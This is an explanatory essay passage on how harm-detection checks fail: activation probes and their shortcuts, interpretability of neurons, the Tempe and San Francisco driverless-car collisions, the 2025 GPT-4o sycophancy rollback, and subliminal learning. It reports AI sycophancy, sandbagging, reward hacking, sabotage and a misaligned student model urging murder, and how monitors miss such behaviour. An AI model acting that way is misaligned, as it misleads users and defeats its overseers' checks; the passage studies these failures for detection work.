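Guessing would have caught about half of them, so that probe must have relied on a feature that made the new prompts look harmless. Its harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. If it had learned to tell questions from instructions, it would have classified any harmful prompt worded as an instruction as harmless. A badly placed threshold may also have contributed. Each new collection was either all harmful or all harmless, and a probe can score harmful prompts higher than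 harmless ones and still place both below its threshold.

As one of several checks for the shortcuts, Wang and colleagues tested a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It was between 84 and 100 per cent accurate on familiar data, and above 95 per cent in most cases. High accuracy on these collections is therefore no evidence that a probe detects anything deeper, although the result doesn't prove that the probes also relied on words.

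A more direct experiment kept the form of each harmful prompt but replaced its content. For example, GPT-4o turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless sentences as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the sentences, the probes flagged 0 to 17 per cent.

Sentence form is the obvious explanation, but the word replacements may have exaggerated the effect. GPT-4o was told to choose similar-looking words, and one of its example answers turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model may treat that as a misspelling of the original. Rewording would remove such oddities along with the sentence form, so the recovery doesn't show how much each contributed to the effect.

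In a final test, the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes did about equally badly on new data whether they read activations from the first, middle or last layer. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not fix the false alarms on bread recipes.

### Is the information missing?

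How to fix a probe that confuses harmful and harmless cases depends on whether the activations lack the information needed to distinguish them or the probe doesn't use it. Better training examples can train a probe to use a difference that is present in the activations, but they can't help if harmful and harmless cases have the same activations. This is the same merging failure that left the colour-only filter unable to protect the wax.

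When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time. The models could therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they may have done so only because they were asked. Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, used such questions for probing in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They added a question to the end of each text, such as whether it contained violence, and applied the probe to the activations that followed. This "prompted probing" needed fewer labelled examples than ordinary probing but more computation by the model.

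*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) has clearer evidence that a model can represent a danger without reporting it. The researchers tested guard models, which screen the actions of other AI systems, on pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final action. The records differed only in the description of the tool the agent had used. One record left out part of it, and that omission made using the tool unsafe. The guards' answers were no better than chance, and sometimes worse, but a direction in their activations ranked the pairs correctly 94 per cent of the time. The ranking fell to near chance when the researchers made the same cut to the description of a tool the agent never used, so the direction was not simply detecting missing text.

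Sometimes a model's activations can't yet contain the information a probe needs. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi gave Gemma two blackmail scenarios with the same opening. Gemma's internal states were indistinguishable until the first word that differed. A model computes the same activations from the same text, so before that word no probe could predict which scenario would follow.

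Their other tests are harder to interpret. One direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original, yet never crossed its alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. Probes on Llama identified a prompt's topic almost perfectly (0.999), but the best one for predicting later behaviour scored 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always giving the more common answer. Sinha suggests the choice of training examples could explain such results, but did not rerun the data.

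The probe in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) predicts whether an agent's next tool call carries a low, medium or high risk. It was 90.3 per cent accurate on one model, but a program that always answered "low" would have been 88.8 per cent accurate, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. However, the probe correctly labelled 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which such a program would have missed.

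A probe can predict what will happen more easily if it only has to estimate a tendency. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) took partial answers that were still safe and had a model continue each one eight times. Partial answers with higher probe scores had a larger share of continuations that became unsafe.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests whether probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can) find anything that isn't already in the text. Some texts revealed the behaviour, for example in the model's instructions or written reasoning. When the researchers filtered out this evidence, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. Probes on these models scored 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and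 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

The scores near 0.5 for sandbagging don't rule out probes for other kinds of hidden misbehaviour, and some newer results are more encouraging. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe detected sabotage by AI agents better than every monitor that read the same steps as text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward.

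A failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is absent. Suppose harmful content raises an activation by 1 and a "how to" question raises it by 2. Each possible total (0, 1, 2 or 3) then identifies one combination. Harmful texts total 1 or 3 and harmless ones total 0 or 2, so no single threshold separates them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines a general version of this problem, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A linear probe can then succeed on the combinations of concepts in its training data and fail on new ones.

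### Probes that worked on new data

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, took more care over the training examples. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, certain words in them gave away the stakes. They therefore had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in many tones, lengths and languages. They also used a word-count classifier to find and discard examples whose stakes could be guessed from words like "minor" or "trivial".

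The probes used activations from Llama 3.3 70B. Their average AUROC was above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, mental health texts and records of tool use. They performed about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute.

At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are high-stakes. The probe would catch 430 of them and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. This makes it too inaccurate for blocking users, but a stronger model could check the flagged conversations with about 1 per cent of the compute needed to check them all. The 570 high-stakes conversations that the probe missed would get no second check unless the developer accepted more false alarms.

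McKenzie and colleagues removed examples with ambiguous stakes, so the tests left out one difficulty of real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned its criteria for "high-stakes", although human annotators largely agreed with its labels. The probe still depended partly on individual words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" until the researchers deleted "emergency". As few as 32 examples from the new setting improved the probes significantly. But the developer still has to decide in advance which concepts to monitor, which McKenzie and colleagues warn could leave blind spots.

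In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The training data had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmless, all written by Claude models from a document setting out what was and wasn't allowed. They also converted the prompts into different languages, ciphers and formats. The tests included kinds of transformation absent from the training data, prompts written by people trying to get dangerous answers, and harmless prompts that look suspicious.

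Their results depended heavily on how a probe combined the scores of a text's tokens. A plain average over a long text hides a few dangerous tokens, as it hid one injury among a thousand features. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a moving average that gives half its weight to the latest token:

average(next) = 0.5 × score + 0.5 × average(now)

The probe's score for a text is the highest value reached at any point in it. Five dangerous tokens in a row that each score 1 bring it to about 0.97, however long the text. This probe performed better than a dedicated classifier that used about 2 per cent as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9 per cent. The probe that used a plain average did worse than the smallest classifier tested.

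Another option that needs little extra compute is to retrain only the last layer of a large model. On the test prompts, this worked about as well as a separate classifier that takes a quarter as much compute to run as the large model. On data like their training set, the retrained models had noticeably larger errors than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts. Results on familiar data would therefore have understated how well the retrained models generalised, whereas such results overstated it for Wang's probes.

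### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. Because harmful requests in this field closely resemble ordinary security work, experts collected harmless look-alikes for the training data, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. The data also included longer conversations about security that never turn malicious.

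The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, but the tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, with the harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of code. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked directly whether each prompt was harmful.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short look-alikes flagged |
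|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe, learned weighting of tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 6.0% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring short window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all the tokens missed attacks in long prompts because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. Using only the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack but also flagged most of the harmless prompts, since some of a million tokens are likely to score high by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest result, so one stray token matters less. An attention probe could also handle long prompts if it was trained on them,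 but that training took 22 times as much compute.

The selected probe missed about 26 per cent of attacks spread over several conversation turns, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's overall error, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, was 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Flash. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Passing the uncertain cases (about 8 per cent of the total) to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

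### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues took their harmful and harmless training prompts from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. In the Anthropic data, both kinds came from the same process. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples whose label could be predicted from a single word, and Kramár and colleagues added harmless prompts that look like attacks. The latter three choices make such shortcuts less useful, as adding the last two rows does in the two-number example.

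The studies also used different measures and tasks. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which falls if all the scores shift on new data. McKenzie and colleagues used AUROC, which doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount. The Anthropic and Google probes each had to recognise one kind of harm, while Wang's had to recognise harmful prompts in general. No study changed the training data while keeping these other factors the same, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Sinha came closest, and in that study the training examples made a large difference.

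### Whether other features would help

Another approach is to describe the activations differently before training the probe. A sparse autoencoder converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Tillman and Mossing used one with about 512,000 features, of which an average of 64 were nonzero per token. If one feature stood for harassment and another for sentence form, a probe might more easily learn to detect harassment rather than sentence form.

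Changing the description doesn't by itself determine which of two equally predictive features the probe should use. In the two-number example, dividing the second number by 3 puts harm and phrasing on the same scale. Training then gives them equal weights, and both new kinds of text fall exactly on the boundary. The probe no longer misclassifies these texts, but classifying them correctly still requires a training example in which harm and phrasing don't occur together.

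Sparse autoencoders also lose information because they set weak features to zero. In tests on a version of GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing found that autoencoder features beat raw activations on most tasks with enough training data. Ten features were nearly enough to detect harassment. Four comparisons tested whether probes trained on English worked on other languages, or whether probes trained on single messages worked on conversations. Autoencoder features generalised worse than raw activations in two of these, while prompted probing did at least as well as raw activations in all four.

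Tillman and Mossing cite three earlier studies that also found poor generalisation with sparse autoencoders. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes this to training that rewards shortcuts. Its modified training substantially improved results on new data, but probes on raw activations still performed better.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a model's individual neurons seemed too confusing to use. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this kind of evidence. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these sides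 have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated concepts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

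Other work compares how many units each description needs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and help predict when they activate. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron has one clear function, a person may have to follow many neurons to understand one prediction.

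A developer can choose neurons for monitoring by their descriptions, without labelled examples, so harm can't be confused with the style of a training collection. Shone and Dunlap tried this on harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The chosen neurons generally detected it better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron with a clear description may also capture the wrong concept. For example, a neuron that responds to explosives may respond to a news report about a bombing as well as to a request for bomb-making instructions, and a developer would need examples of both to check.

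## Two driverless-car collisions and the categories the cars used

Driverless cars sort the objects around them into categories such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian", and use the category to predict where each object will go next. A wrong category can therefore lead to a wrong action even if the sensors work. Investigators have reconstructed two collisions with pedestrians in enough detail to trace how the cars' categories affected their actions from one fraction of a second to the next.

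### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber was testing its own driving software in the car, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out how the software predicted movement:

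1. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect an object, and the software classifies it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other".
2. The category determines the object's goal. The software generally expects a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. An "other" object has no goal, so the software treats it as stationary. A pedestrian has no goal either, unless there is a crosswalk nearby.
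3. The software predicts a path from the goal and from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.
4. If the category changes, the software ignores the tracking history and starts again.

The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

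| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
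| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking from left to right, and none of these paths crosses the road. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved about six metres sideways between the first row and the last. But each time the category changed, the software treated her as a new object with no history. For about a second the category stayed at "bicycle" and some history built up again, but the software still predicted a path along the lane because that was the goal it assigned to bicycles.

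Discarding the history was a merging failure, because it gave a person halfway across the road the same description as an object that had always stood there. The missing goal of crossing was closer to a labelling failure. A correct category might have been enough by itself, because if the software had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction, even without a goal.

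Uber's staff knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. The company's training course prepared operators for this, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

### The second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another route, without warning the operator. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake. If not, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Uber said it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

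When the one-second delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough estimate, braking at once, within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph, because the braking had to build up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

An earlier prediction would have helped far more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away. Braking at about 3 metres per second squared, less than half the limit, would have stopped it in time.

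### The other causes in Tempe

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the collision. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

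The NTSB listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had no safety division, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB also listed Arizona's light oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

An attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented the death without any change to Uber's categories. But both were backups, and the car needed them because its software had predicted the wrong path.

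### Changing the description

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its category changes and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. When Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

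The replay supports the view that a different description would have saved her. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because Uber made several at once and also improved the classification. Keeping the history might not have been enough if the software had still classified her as a bicycle with the goal of following its lane.

Assigning pedestrians a goal of crossing could also make a car brake for people who are only standing at the kerb. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph. Uber's result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

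Unnecessary braking can also cause harm. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. In 2024 the driverless taxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars because the cars could brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind, Smart Cities Dive reported.

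Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on, and it put a second employee back in each car.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal, throwing her into the next lane. A Cruise car with nobody inside ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data, and Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's report, partly redacted, with a state regulator.

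The car had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute and had classified both her and the Nissan correctly. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software compared those paths only with the car's route. It had no rule for a collision between two other road users, so the car did not slow down.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had time to stop. Exponent's figures support this, since the Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before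 the Cruise car did, and braking to a stop from the Cruise car's speed takes about 1.2 seconds. An ordinary driver would probably not have stopped in time, because people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over. It used three pieces of information:

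- The type of object. The software distinguished motor vehicles and other large objects from everything else, and treated everything else as a vulnerable road user.
- The side of the car that the object had hit: front, rear, left or right. The software worked this out from the object's tracked position just before the impact.
- The estimated severity, which depended partly on the other two.

Just before the impact, the software lost track of the pedestrian and classified her only intermittently. It still treated her as a vulnerable road user, because it treated unknown objects that way too. But the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software misjudged her position and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.

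For a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but for the side impact, the software directed it to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

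A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### What would have kept the car still

The dragging had different causes from the first impact. The Nissan's driver knocked the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car but had no part in what the car did after it stopped. The car would have stayed still if it had recorded the impact as frontal, and probably also if its map had been correct.

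Neither correction would let the software determine whether somebody is under the car, and none of its four categories for the side of impact covers that case. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. If the software cannot establish this, the car should wait for remote staff. In the San Francisco collision, remote staff had a video connection within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

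Waiting would block traffic, and Cruise had already faced public criticism over stranded cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians and counted only five collisions, three with injuries (*ODI Resume*, 2025). A rule limited to known collisions with pedestrians would therefore have stopped very few cars. But in the San Francisco collision, the software lost its classification of the pedestrian. A useful rule would also have to cover impacts with unknown objects, such as debris, so it would hold up traffic more often.

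Cruise updated its collision detection software and recalled the old version from 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the updated car would have stayed still after the San Francisco collision. It estimates that the old software could have led to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The filing gives no figure for unnecessary stops under the new software, and Cruise has since closed down, so nobody can now measure one from its cars in service.

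Cruise's conduct after the crash made its position worse. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. But in most of the first meetings with officials, Cruise's representatives played a video without mentioning the dragging aloud, and connection problems may have interrupted the video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, as it announced in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise's staff had first categorized the event as a minor collision, and took about two hours to change it to a major one with an injury.

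### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis up to June 2026 and found that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

This measure has an important advantage over a car's own records because it counts a crash if somebody is hurt, regardless of how the software classified the person or the impact. It would therefore include the collisions in both Tempe and San Francisco. But a simple count gives a bruise and a death the same weight. In San Francisco, the first impact had already injured the pedestrian, so the count would be the same whether or not the car then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

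Dangerous driving that hurts nobody does not count either. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a separate incident in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, according to Aguilar Prieto's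 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

Waymo says it knows of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, so these entries add nothing to the injury-crash count. The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the entries were safe. If each entry had a one in ten chance of injuring a worker, three entries would still happen without injuring a worker 73 per cent of the time.

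Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the first, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The DMV will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering closures. The DMV will have to count those entries directly to tell whether the next corrections succeed, because the injury-crash rate could stay low even if they fail.

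## Two language-model harms that the checks did not look for

The California DMV can count entries into closed lanes because it already knows which event to look for. OpenAI had no such count for flattery in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. That July, researchers described a different harm that passes from model to model through training data that looks harmless.

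### Flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

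OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

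Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.88 to 0.74. If that share rises to 40 per cent and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI checked the new model in four ways before releasing it.

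| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
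| Hands-on testing by experts | Whatever the testers noticed | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not asked the expert testers to look for it. The company had already discussed the risk for some time, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against it. OpenAI had a written category for the harm but no check that used it. This was a labelling failure, because anyone who read the model's answers could see the flattery.

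The user trial had a separate weakness, because a thumbs-up could mean that an answer helped the user or merely pleased them. A larger trial would have measured the same mixture of the two more precisely. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and people do usually rate advice before they have had time to find out whether it was good.

The testers' unease was the only warning, and OpenAI had to weigh it against good scores everywhere else. It launched the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

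### The tests OpenAI added

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics were good. A simple sycophancy test could show the model the same essay twice, once from a user who claims to have written it and once from a user who dislikes it, and count how often the verdict changes. This would separate flattery from deserved praise using only the model's answers.

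OpenAI took longer to test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. In May it was researching the subject but had not made it part of the launch process, and by October it had a test. In an addendum to the system card for GPT-5 (the document that describes a model's safety testing), OpenAI compared the August and October versions of the model on a scale where 1 is best. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. Scores in other categories changed much less. For example, threatening harassment rose from 0.653 to 0.706, and extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925.

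More than 170 mental health experts had helped with the October version, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that safety tests for later models will also include the new categories.

The August scores are more informative than the October gain. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 already showed meaningful improvements over GPT-4o in sycophancy and emotional reliance, but GPT-5 scored only about half of the maximum for emotional reliance on the new test. The October gain is harder to interpret because OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model towards it and also wrote the test. OpenAI also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

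A test that scores one answer at a time can also miss a harm that builds up slowly. In a later post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that signs of risk may be spread across many messages. OpenAI now gives the model safety summaries to address this, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries, so a trial based on user preferences would have given no reason to add them.

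### A liking for owls, sent as numbers

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up traits from its teacher even if the text has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told a teacher, GPT-4.1, that it loved owls.
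2. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They filtered the answers, keeping only those that consisted of numbers in the requested format.
4. They trained a student on the remaining lists and asked about its favourite animal. The student had started as an identical copy of GPT-4.1 and never received the instruction about owls.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), which summarises the version published in *Nature* that April. The figure was 12 per cent for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

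The researchers then used a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious answers. Scientific American reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still became misaligned. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that the student's answer to what it would do as ruler of the world was to eliminate humanity, and its advice to a user who was fed up with her husband was to murder him in his sleep. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that students of well-behaved teachers stayed well behaved, so training on numbers alone was not enough to cause the misalignment.

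Traits transferred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. A GPT-4.1 teacher's preference for owls did not transfer to a student built on Qwen, a different company's model.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. A model with two weights, u and v, is enough to show how the theorem works. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a number question is u + v, and its preference for owls is u.

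Training the teacher to like owls raises its u to 0.1, which also raises its number answer to 0.1. The student starts from the same zeros and trains only to give the teacher's number answer. That answer depends equally on both weights, so gradient descent (the usual training method, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error) raises each of them to 0.05. The student now gives the teacher's number answer and has half of the teacher's liking for owls, although nothing in its training mentioned them.

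A second student's number answer is also u + v, but its liking for owls is u − v. The same training on identical data raises both weights to 0.05, so its liking for owls stays at 0.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the general result as follows. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of how strongly each weight affects each output the student copies. The student's first step is then proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is proportional to

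Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher if the copied outputs reflect the teacher's change at all. The proof assumes that both models start from the same weights, that the teacher has moved only a little, and that the student takes one small step. It doesn't cover the thousands of steps in real training, during which J changes.

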